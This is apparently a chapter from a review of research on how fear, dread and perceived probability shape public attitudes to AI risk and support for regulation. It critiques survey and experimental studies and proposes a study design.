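*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports that the median price people would pay to avoid a certain shock was $19.86, nearly double the price to avoid a 99% chance of one. People seem to have cared a lot about whether the shock was impossible, possible or certain, and much less about how likely a possible shock was, so "probability neglect" is not quite the right description of this result. Rottenstreich and Hsee predicted this pattern for outcomes that arouse strong feelings.

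An obvious objection is that people know how to price a $20 loss but not a shock. Pachur and colleagues dealt with this by asking 40 students in Basel what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects. Each student then chose between drugs, and between matching money losses set at the student's own prices. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug gives her a 15% chance of fever and the other a 10% chance of insomnia, so the expected losses are 3 francs and 2.5 francs, and she should take the second. If she ignores the probabilities, she'll take the first, because she minds fever less. Students picked the option with the better expected value 61% of the time with money and 49% of the time with side effects, and they reversed their choice between matching problems 46% of the time. Some of those reversals are surely noise, but in a third study,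 which recorded what people looked at before choosing, they gave less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

*Money does not stink* used the same sort of matching with real losses and real unpleasant smells, and also found that people were less sensitive to probability when the outcome was a smell.

The record on replication is worse. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% when it was certain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* entry, part of an online atlas of replications, lists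 no other attempt, so the shock result has support from related studies but apparently no direct replication. The failed replication involved a pleasant outcome, so it is less damaging to a theory about dread, but an original effect that large should not have vanished if the general account were right.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran their own shock experiment, in which the shock could really happen. They asked 70 law students how much money they would demand to accept one. For a shock that day, the median was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening. The experiment had no comparison with a money loss, so it cannot show that emotion was responsible. Students did not demand more for a shock a year away, although Zeckhauser and Sunstein had expected them to because of the longer anxious wait. Their prediction was close to Loewenstein's account of dread.

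All these studies compare different outcomes. Sunstein's arsenic experiment is closer to what AI researchers need, because it keeps the outcome the same and changes how gruesomely the text describes it. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average answer by similar dollar amounts in both groups, $123 with the bland description and $108 with the gruesome one, although the percentage increases reported earlier look very different. The results would have looked much the same if the gruesome description had added about $50 to everybody's answer without making anyone neglect probability.

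Zeckhauser and Sunstein's repeat at Harvard is better evidence. With the bland description, the average amount students would pay rose from $59 to $241 as the risk increased tenfold. With the gruesome one, it rose only from $212 to $250. The difference between these increases is large in dollars as well as in percentages, and they report it as highly significant. But each of the four groups had only 13 to 20 students. The gruesome text also described the cancer as "intensely painful", which is information about severity as well as an appeal to emotion.

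### The same design for AI

To apply this design to AI, a researcher could tell half of her participants that forecasters put the chance of an AI disaster in the next twenty years at 1%, and tell the other half 20%. (If she can find real forecasts at both levels, she doesn't need to deceive anyone.) Within each half, some read a bland account of the disaster and some read a vivid one that follows a family through the first nights without power or water. Both accounts should have the same death toll, cause, source and length. Afterwards, participants can give some of a $10 bonus to AI safety research. The average gifts below are invented to show what three theories would predict.

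| | Bland, 1% | Bland, 20% | Vivid, 1% | Vivid, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate matters | $1 | $4 | $1 | $4 |
| Vividness adds a fixed amount | $1 | $4 | $2 | $5 |
| Vividness causes probability neglect | $1 | $4 | $3.50 | $4 |

The bland groups are essential because they help test whether people understand the probabilities. If gifts in these groups are the same at both probabilities, people may just not know what to make of the numbers. That is one reason to use 1% and 20%, which are easier to understand than one in 100,000 and one in a million.

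Participants may not believe the figure they are given. Someone already convinced that the chance is 50% won't necessarily lower it to 1% because a survey mentions a forecast. The vivid story could also raise gifts partly by making the disaster seem more likely. Sunstein admits that this is often hard to distinguish from neglect of probability in practice. The researcher should ask participants what they now think the chance is. If the vivid groups give higher answers, she can adjust for them statistically, but this has the same problem as b because she didn't randomise those beliefs.

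Vivid stories can also arouse an unintended emotion. Sunstein describes experiments in which a tenfold difference in risk affected how people responded to radon but not to nuclear waste. The researchers attributed this to outrage, because someone is to blame for nuclear waste, whereas radon seeps into basements naturally. A vivid AI story that includes a reckless company would probably provoke outrage too, so the company should appear in both accounts or in neither.

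The study would have to be large because the test for probability neglect compares two differences, so its margin of error is twice that of a test of vividness alone. With 1,000 people in four equal groups, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.35 standard deviations. With groups the size of those at Harvard, the effect would have to be roughly 1.4 standard deviations to give the same chance, which is very large for a change of wording.

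### What can still go wrong

Asking about regret can change the answers that follow. In the balloon experiment described earlier, students who had been told to imagine regretting a risk took fewer risks, and people do something similar when they answer a survey question about regret. Some researchers deliberately use such questions as a treatment, as in an organ-donor trial covered later under giving. Putting "How much would you regret doing nothing?" just before a question about regulation may therefore create some of the support that the survey records. The easiest check is to leave the regret question out for a random half of the sample and see whether their support differs from that of the other half.

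Texts that differ in emotion usually differ in other ways too. In the science-funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people in the main group imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of funding cuts, while one of the comparison groups read about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. The first story is about a loss and the second is about a success, so the difference between the groups can't be attributed only to how personal the story felt. The fear and hope articles about AI discussed later have the same problem. A frightening article may contain better arguments or seem more credible, and either could change readers' minds without frightening them. Using several articles of each kind makes it less likely that a quirk of one article produces the whole result.

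Finally, most of these studies measure what people say they would do. In Welch's joke experiment, many of the students who agreed to perform changed their minds on the day. A real donation is better evidence than a stated intention, although giving away part of a bonus received five minutes earlier is very different from giving away savings. Sunstein expects markets to correct some neglect of probability, because wages and car prices respond to differences in risk even if many individuals do not. Donors to AI safety get no such correction, because they rarely learn whether a gift reduced the risk.

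The table shows what each design can establish if its assumptions hold, and the mistake it most easily leads to.

| Design | What it identifies | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| One question about "concern" | How many people choose each answer | Treating a mix of fear, estimate and opinion as one of them |
| Regression that adds emotion to estimates | Whether emotion improves the prediction of support | Crediting emotion with beliefs that the estimates measured badly |
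| Randomised article with mediation analysis | The article's total effect, and its effect on fear | Treating b as causal when an unmeasured trait affects both fear and support |
| Crossed probability and vividness | Whether vividness changes the response to a stated probability | Assuming that the vivid text changed only emotion |
| Crossed design with real donations | The same, for actual giving | Assuming that people treat a bonus like their own savings |

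## Surveys of feeling, perceived risk and support for policy

Most evidence about public attitudes to AI comes from surveys. Many of them ask how risky AI is without asking about fear, and researchers disagree about how much the answers reflect feeling.

### The psychometric paradigm

That disagreement began with older technologies. In the 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues developed the psychometric paradigm, a method for comparing how people see different hazards. In one early study, students and members of the League of Women Voters rated 30 hazards on several scales. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. People saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded.

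To get a dread factor from such ratings, researchers first average them across participants, giving each hazard one score on each scale. They then calculate how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the hazards, and use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could account for those correlations. Slovic's best-known analysis has two dimensions, one for dread and one for how well people understand the hazard.

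Suppose a researcher asks people to rate how catastrophic, how uncontrollable and how dreaded each hazard is, and each of the three scales correlates 0.8 with the other two. A single combined score then captures (1 + 2 × 0.8)/3, or 87%, of the variation in all three, and she might reasonably name it "dread". But a score that left out the dread scale would still correlate 0.98 with the original, so it would rank the hazards in almost the same order without anyone having reported a feeling.

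Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that the psychometric paradigm explains much less than its reputation suggests, leaving most of the variation in perceived risk and policy attitudes unexplained. He also says that researchers have not measured dread properly and that it predicts little. Many studies have reproduced the original results, but this does not reassure him, because almost all of them used the same method and would repeat its mistakes.

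Griffiths found that the dread factor mostly reflects ratings of severity, which gives some support to the complaint about measurement. If he is right, a strong link between the dread factor and support for AI regulation may exist only because people want to regulate things that might kill many people.

Defenders can reply to the complaint about unexplained variation that the method was built to explain why people in general see nuclear power as riskier than X-rays, not why one person sees more risk in nuclear power than her neighbour does. In the early study, the researchers could predict each group's average risk judgments almost perfectly from its ratings of dread and lethality and its estimates of deaths. The method does less well with individual ratings, but in a later study of ecological hazards the difference was much smaller than critics often report.

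This defence is fair but doesn't help much here. The frightened woman and the calm man are looking at the same hazard, so the second question is the one that matters for them.

### Seventy-one AI scenarios

Philipp Brauner and his colleagues at RWTH Aachen University have applied a version of the method to AI. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), they surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, chosen to resemble the adult population. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the public's answers with those of 119 academic AI experts.

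Each person in both groups rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". The scales included how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and its "value", meaning whether it would be positive or negative if it happened. None of the scales covered control, catastrophe or dread, so the data cannot produce a dread factor.

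The table shows average ratings for some of the statements, on scales from −100 to +100.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Value: public | Value: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 | −43 | −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −46 | −51 |
| makes political decisions | −17 | 4 | 63 | 55 | −50 | −29 |
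| independently writes news | 56 | 81 | 50 | 70 | −23 | −39 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 60 | 36 | −11 | 4 | 50 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 79 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 61 |

The public's risk ratings are hard to interpret. People rated AI that destroys humanity as less of a personal risk than AI that writes the news, which might be because they thought news-writing was much more likely. But they also rated it as less risky than AI that makes political decisions, which they thought was about equally unlikely. If people were rating severity, alone or combined with likelihood, they would have rated extinction as the greater risk of those two. The benefit ratings are even odder, since people considered AI that creates valuable art less useful than AI that destroys humanity (−38 against −29).

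The speed of the survey may be partly responsible. The median participant took 9.8 minutes to give 75 ratings and answer other questions, which left less than eight seconds for each rating. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick reactions rather than careful assessments. Some participants probably also clicked without much thought, which would pull an extreme average towards the middle.

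The experts' answers about extinction make more sense, because they considered it extremely unlikely and extremely bad, and gave it a middling risk rating. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, but their figures show that the experts felt more negative. Each statement received only about 25 expert ratings, compared with about 230 from the public, so the expert averages could easily be off by 20 points by chance.

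### Risk, benefit and overall value

The affect heuristic implies that people rate AI from one overall feeling, so those who see more risk should see less benefit. People who saw more risk did tend to see less benefit, with a correlation between each person's average risk and average benefit ratings of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. The weaker correlation among experts may mean that they relied less on a general feeling and more on what they knew about each application.

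Part of both correlations, however, comes from which statements each person happened to rate. Across the 71 statements, those that people found riskier also tended to be those they found less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. Someone given statements about warfare, surveillance and crime would therefore give high risk ratings and low benefit ratings, whatever her general feeling about AI.

Likelihood had almost no correlation with value across the statements (0.05). This is poor evidence of probability neglect, because the value question asked people to assume that the development had happened, which gave them no reason to consider its likelihood. The risk question did not ask them to assume this, and the correlation between likelihood and risk was also small (0.15) and not statistically significant. That result is more suggestive of probability neglect, but it is still weak evidence because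 the statements differed in so many ways.

The most striking figure in the 2024 study comes from a regression across the 71 statements, which predicts average value from average risk and average benefit:

value ≈ −0.50 × risk + 0.71 × benefit

The equation explains 96.4% of the variation in value. Benefit has the larger weight, so Brauner and colleagues infer that demonstrating AI's benefits is the key to improving attitudes.

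It would be easy to conclude that anyone who knows how risky and useful a person thinks an application is can predict almost exactly how that person feels about it. But the regression uses averages, which hide most of the differences between people. Suppose that a statement's average risk and benefit explain only 10% of the variation in individual value ratings, and that the other 90% consists of personal differences unrelated to them. Averaging 230 ratings divides those personal differences by 230, but leaves the 10% intact. The share explained is then

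0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90/230) = 0.96

In any survey with enough participants, the averages can fit almost perfectly even if they reveal very little about any one person.

Brauner and colleagues also ran the regression across people, using each person's averages over the 15 statements. Risk and benefit explained 82% of the variation in value among the public and 55% among the experts. These figures are still high, perhaps partly because each person gave all three kinds of rating within the same few minutes, and because "useful" is close in meaning to "positive". Age, gender, and people's readiness to use technology in general and AI in particular together explained only 6% of the variation in perceived risk, 10% in benefit and 7% in value.

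### Experts and the public

On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). They were also less negative about them overall (−4 against −20). Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts both see less risk and give it less weight, but whether they give it less weight depends on which regression is used.

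| | Weight of risk: public | Weight of risk: experts | Weight of benefit: public | Weight of benefit: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across people | −0.36 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Across statements | −0.50 | −0.48 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The first row shows that people who saw more risk in AI than others in their group were also more negative about it, but the difference was small among experts and much larger among the public. The second row shows that experts rated riskier applications lower by about as much as the public did, so experts do care about risk.

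The gap between the two groups' risk weights in the first row is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. Brauner and colleagues rely on a combined regression with a term for group membership. That term shows whether the groups give different value ratings at the same levels of risk and benefit, but not whether they weigh risk differently.

The groups differ in more than expertise. The experts had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78% of the experts were men. Older people in the German sample saw more risk in AI, so some of the gap may be due to age. The researchers recruited experts through their own contacts and by emailing authors and conference speakers. Of the 119 recruited, 62 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, not as experts. The expert group answered in English and the public in German.

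Sjöberg offers another explanation for gaps like this. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* argues that experts see risk much as the public does, unless they are responsible for managing it, in which case they judge it to be drastically smaller. Some academic AI researchers may feel this responsibility for AI, and many have careers that depend on it. The survey cannot separate the effects of responsibility and career interest from the effect of knowing more.

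Neither study measured support for particular policies. The closest measure was a question to the public about what AI governance should focus on. Human control and supervision was the most popular answer (45%), followed by transparency (13%).

### Perceived risk and support for slowing AI

The US Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey did ask about policy. Between May and July 2023, 1,099 adults rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed their answers.

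| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally | 4.39 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA | 4.94 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations | 5.07 |
| I support regulation that slows down AI development | 4.90 |
| I support banning AI that is smarter than humans | 4.66 |

The average respondent leaned slightly against the claim that extinction is likely but still leaned towards banning AI that is smarter than humans. These views are compatible, because a person could think a small chance of extinction is enough to justify a ban, or could want one for other reasons, such as jobs.

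Bullock and colleagues averaged the first four statements into a scale of perceived risk. Among people with similar demographics, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI systems, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher on support for bans. Adding perceived risk to their statistical model raised the share of variation in support that it explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI and from 20% to 46% for bans. These relationships are strong for an opinion survey, but because of the confounding discussed earlier, they do not show that perceived risk causes support. Bullock and colleagues say that they could not test causation.

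The scale also can't distinguish the frightened woman from the calm man. Neither thinks AI is "likely" to cause extinction, and both would presumably agree that it "may" be harmful. If she agreed strongly because she was afraid and he agreed mildly because he was not, the survey would record her as perceiving more risk. The results could therefore mean that people act on their estimates, or that fear makes them agree with alarming statements and support bans.

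The format of the questions may have inflated the correlations. For all the risk statements, and all but one of the policy statements, agreement counts as more risk or more support, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both. The exception, a statement opposing regulation that slows AI, averaged 3.40. It would have averaged 3.10 if everyone had answered consistently, so people seem to have agreed a little too readily. The effect can't be very large, because the statements about trusting AI had the same format and people who agreed with them supported slowing AI less.

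Bullock and colleagues report that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only after adjusting for other kinds of trust. Without the adjustment, people who said they trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems, which went with less support for regulation. Among people with the same level of trust in companies and AI, those with more trust in government were slightly more supportive, with a coefficient of 0.08 for a single question about trust and 0.16 for an index that also covered whether governments are able to regulate AI. A campaign that selected people only for their trust in government would therefore reach a group less inclined than average to slow AI down.

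### Emotions towards AI

In *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Lee and colleagues asked 1,206 US adults how angry, fearful and hopeful they were about AI, and how much they heard about it from the media and from other people. Those who got more information from the media supported AI more, especially if they were angrier or less hopeful about it. Hearing about AI from other people was not significantly associated with support.

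One interpretation is that media coverage persuades some of AI's critics to support it. Another is that hopeful people already support AI however much they read, so coverage can do little to increase their support. The survey also can't rule out reverse causation, since people who come to like AI may start reading more about it.

Choi and colleagues had good reason to measure fear, hope and anger separately. Fear and hope are about what may happen, whereas people are usually angry about something that someone has already done. Someone who is angry that AI companies used artists' work without permission may want strict rules without fearing a disaster. Combining anger and fear in a single "negative emotion" score would make concern about AI look more like fear than it is.

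Babiker, Almourad and colleagues, in *Do emotions matter in AI?* (2026), asked whether emotion explains the link between perceived risk and trust. They gave 316 people in the UK and 323 in Arab Gulf states four scenarios that differed in how much the AI did on its own and how much was at stake. After each scenario, people rated the risk, their emotional response and their trust in the AI. Those who saw more risk trusted the AI less and responded less positively to it, and these links were stronger when the stakes were higher.

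The researchers then ran a mediation analysis in which perceived risk affects emotion and emotion affects trust. In the UK, emotional response "fully" mediated the link between risk and trust when both automation and stakes were low, and partially mediated it in the other three scenarios. In the Gulf states, it partially mediated the link in all four scenarios.

Full mediation normally means that the part of the link left after accounting for emotion was not statistically significant. The links were weakest in the low-stakes scenario, so the remaining part was smaller and harder to detect. Full mediation there probably doesn't mean that emotion mattered most in that scenario. The order of events is also an assumption, since a bad feeling about an AI system could have come first and raised the risk rating.

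Fear of AI may also reflect a person's temperament as well as their view of AI. Brauner and colleagues cite research by Sindermann and colleagues that linked fear of AI to neuroticism in both China and Germany. Someone who is anxious about most things will probably report fear of AI and may also want more protection from the government in general. If a survey doesn't measure general anxiety, researchers could mistake the resulting correlation for an effect of AI fear on support for AI policy.

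Choi and colleagues measured support for AI, and Babiker and colleagues measured trust in particular systems, so neither survey measured support for policy directly. People can support AI or trust a system and still want regulation, just as many people support aviation and trust their airline while wanting strict safety rules. Those rules may be one reason they trust the airline.

### Fear and dread about climate change

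Climate research also gives a reason to measure fear and dread separately. In a 2026 survey of 418 people in the UK, more fear about climate change was associated with more support for climate policy, while more dread was associated with less. If the same is true of AI, these associations might cancel out in a survey that treats fear and dread as one emotion.

The avoidance described earlier could explain the result, if people who put climate change out of their minds also avoid thinking about policies to deal with it. Or people may feel dread because they believe the disaster is coming whatever anyone does, and so see little point in costly policies.

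A negative result for dread can also arise when dread on its own goes with more support. Suppose fear correlates 0.5 with support for policy, dread correlates 0.3 with it, and fear and dread correlate 0.8 with each other. A regression that includes both gives dread a weight of

(0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.28

Here, people who feel more dread support policy more overall, but less when compared with others who are equally afraid. The association with trust in government changed sign similarly in the AIMS data. With 418 people, a simple correlation also has a margin of error of about ±0.1, so a small effect of dread could be due to chance.

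Even a solid result about climate policy might not apply to AI. Many climate policies require households to pay more for fuel or change how they travel, which gives people who would rather not think about the problem a further reason to oppose them. A law that slows down a few AI companies requires much less of most voters. Someone who dreads an AI disaster could support the law in a poll and then stop thinking about the subject. Dread might have more effect on activities that need sustained attention, such as following the issue or giving money regularly.

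People have also had decades to form views on climate change, and many can already see some of its effects. Their dread may come with a settled belief about whether policy works. Fewer people probably have such a belief about AI, so dread of AI could still either raise or lower their support for policy. The avoidance explanation doesn't depend on these differences, and it is the best reason to expect a similar result for AI.

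### What poll questions measure

News stories about public fear of AI often rely on polls that ask about concern rather than fear. Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned. YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI will bring about the end of the human race. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears does ask how afraid people are of each item on a long list.

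The table classifies these questions and the main questions from the studies above. A forecast is a belief about what will happen, and an evaluation is a judgment of how good or bad something is.

| Question | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| How afraid are you of this? | Chapman | Feeling |
| How much anger, fear or hope do you feel about AI? | Choi and colleagues | Feeling |
| What is your emotional response to this system? | Babiker and colleagues | Feeling |
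| Does more AI in daily life make you feel excited or concerned? | Pew | Feeling and evaluation |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov | Feeling, forecast and evaluation |
| Will this happen within ten years? | Brauner and colleagues | Forecast |
| Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | Bullock and colleagues | Forecast |
| How risky is this for you personally? | Brauner and colleagues | Forecast and evaluation |
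| Would this be positive or negative if it happened? | Brauner and colleagues | Evaluation |
| Do you support slowing AI development? | Bullock and colleagues | Evaluation of a policy |

The choice of question can change who counts as worried. On the Chapman question, the frightened woman would say she is very afraid and the calm man would say he isn't. On the YouGov question, both might say they are very concerned. On the AIMS statement about extinction, both would disagree. All three polls could be accurate, but a journalist could use the YouGov result to report widespread fear of extinction and the AIMS result to report that most people dismiss it.

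A mixed question also makes trends hard to explain. If the share of people who are more concerned than excited rises, people may have become more afraid, come to expect more harm without feeling more afraid, or only become less excited. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Brauner and colleagues describe a survey by Kelley and colleagues of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, which used the words "exciting", "useful", "worrying" and "futuristic". People in the US, Canada and Australia mostly expressed worry, while those in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. The difference could reflect mood, or reasonable differences in what people expect AI to do for their own country.

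None of the questions in the table is about how people expect to feel later. The answers therefore wouldn't distinguish someone who doesn't care from a voter who feels no fear today but expects she would deeply regret having opposed safety rules if a disaster followed.

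## Experiments that change what people feel about AI

Surveys show that people who see more danger in AI want more regulation, but they can't show whether fear is the reason. Experiments test this more directly by giving some people something frightening to read or watch, but almost anything that frightens people about AI also gives them information about it.

### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

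For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article about AI. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and might one day cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Participants then reported what they had felt while reading and answered questions about AI.

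The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2% of people rated existential risk from AI as "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk "extremely low". If the groups were equal in size, about 27 people chose the top rating after reading the fear article, compared with 6 in the control group, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

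A mediation analysis suggested that the fear article raised perceived risk mainly by increasing readers' fear. Readers also found that article less credible, which partly offset the effect.

The results for policy were different. The student asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI in the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Average support was highest among people who read the hope article, but apparently not because it made them hopeful. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, and the hope article aroused less fear. It seems to have made up for this by being more credible and by persuading readers that regulation would work. This fits the earlier point that people have more reason to act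 on a threat they dread if they think acting will remove it.

The student also asked about a six-month pause on some AI development. The fear article had the largest effect on support for a pause, with fear raising support and hope lowering it. Women and older people were also more likely to support a pause. Both the fear and the hope article slightly increased people's intentions to read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it within six months, and both emotions seemed to contribute.

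There was only one article of each kind, and the articles differed in content as well as emotion. The hope article described progress in reducing the risk, so readers who gave lower estimates than those who read the fear article may have been responding to better news. Asking people about their emotions helps, but the mediation results have the usual weakness that the student measured those emotions rather than assigning them. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so a few of the significant results are likely to be flukes. The effect on perceived existential risk is the most convincing, because it appeared on every measure of that risk. The dissertation is unpublished, and it predates much of the AI progress that might now affect how people read such articles.

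### Headlines about extinction

People often complain that warnings of extinction distract from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the US, between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

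The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed people's average answers compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Judgment | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
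| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the numbers in the bottom four rows is negative, but most would be if the headlines had distracted people. That one narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in Study 3. In Study 1, reading about extinction even made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. The affect heuristic could explain that, if the headlines made people feel worse about AI in general. But readers could also have reasoned that a technology able to wipe out humanity could spread misinformation too.

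The effects on existential risk were small. An increase of 0.25 is about 6% of the range of a five-point scale, and an increase of 0.31 is about 3% of the range of a ten-point scale. The question behind these results asked how likely people thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that this wording may mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about each.

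Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact as about the same if they occurred. They probably did not think biased decisions would matter as much as human extinction. The ten-point scale may partly explain the similar ratings, because someone who gives bias an 8 can rate extinction only two points higher. German participants in the survey described earlier gave similarly puzzling answers when they rated AI scenarios.

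These results don't show whether fear, or any other feeling, caused the change in people's beliefs. Study 2 included a question about feelings towards AI, but the article reports no results for it or for the questions about support for AI policy. The experiments are still good evidence of how headlines affect beliefs, because they used large samples and hypotheses registered in advance.

### Good news and bad news about AI

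Longer texts can have larger effects. In a US experiment in May 2024, some people read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read an equally long article on how AI could harm them, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The table shows the changes compared with the control group, on seven-point scales.

| | Benefits article | Risks article |
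|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation is important | not significant | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | not significant | +0.31 |

The risks article changed people's expectations of AI about four times as much as their views on regulation. Many people may already have favoured regulation, or doubted that the federal government would do it well.

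Bad news changed expectations twice as much as good news did. The researchers did not ask about emotions, so we can't tell whether this is connected to the finding that dread outweighs savouring. The article on risks may just have made a better case. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which they could not do in the control group because it had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

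Very short warnings seem to have little effect. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 58% of people who read nothing supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read one sentence warning that it could "spell the end of humanity".

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. Emotion isn't needed to explain this result, because people who learn that AI is good for the environment have less reason to want environmental rules for it.

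Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, measured fear and hope in two German experiments with more than 850 people each. In the first, people read an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Versions of the article stressed either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as human-like, machine-like or neither. They report that the progress version raised trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and that neither fear nor hope accounted for the increase.

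But the 0.43 applies only to articles that described the chatbot as neither human-like nor machine-like. In the same statistical model, the difference was 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03 for human-like chatbots and 0.43 − 0.48 = −0.05 for machine-like ones. Across the three kinds of article, the difference averaged about 0.14, so there was little effect for emotion to explain.

In the second experiment, people read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, reported their emotions, and then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Which article they read made no detectable difference to their trust in the chatbot. However, those who read the progress version felt less fear, and people who felt less fear trusted the chatbot more, giving an indirect effect of 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. Hope again played no part. Silva Luna and colleagues warn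 that their samples were probably too small to detect small indirect effects, so emotion could have mattered a little more than these results suggest. Trust in a chatbot is also very different from support for measures against a catastrophe.

### Newer tests of warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave another group of 97 people extracts from three articles about the dangers of AI, including catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. There was no clear evidence of a change in their average answers about losing control of AI, although one might expect such articles to affect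 those answers most.

The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. The factor for safety testing was 37, meaning the data were 37 times more likely if the average view had changed than if it had not. For AI's effect on society, the factor was about 147,000.

The articles may not have caused the fall in confidence in safety testing, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and everybody answered them in the same order. If the later questions described harder tasks, confidence would have fallen even without the articles. The other 718 participants answered the same questions but read neutral descriptions of AI, so comparing the two groups' changes would have been a better test. The result for society does not have this problem, because that question was the same both times.

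Some campaigners argue that talking about extinction is a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers, several of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, attribute this partly to avoidance, because people dislike being reminded of death and become defensive when told that everyone will die.

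This is close to what the dread model predicts for people who can relieve their dread by not thinking about its cause. But Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research showing that most people consider an AI catastrophe unlikely, and those people have a simpler reason to ignore the message. The ranking fits both explanations. The researchers also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which they say changed opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They argue that many viewers had lived through the Second World War, so the destruction of whole cities was not abstract to them.

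The ranking is consistent with the Oxford experiment, where articles about catastrophe increased support for regulation. That experiment compared reading those articles with reading nothing about AI risk, not with reading articles about jobs or children.

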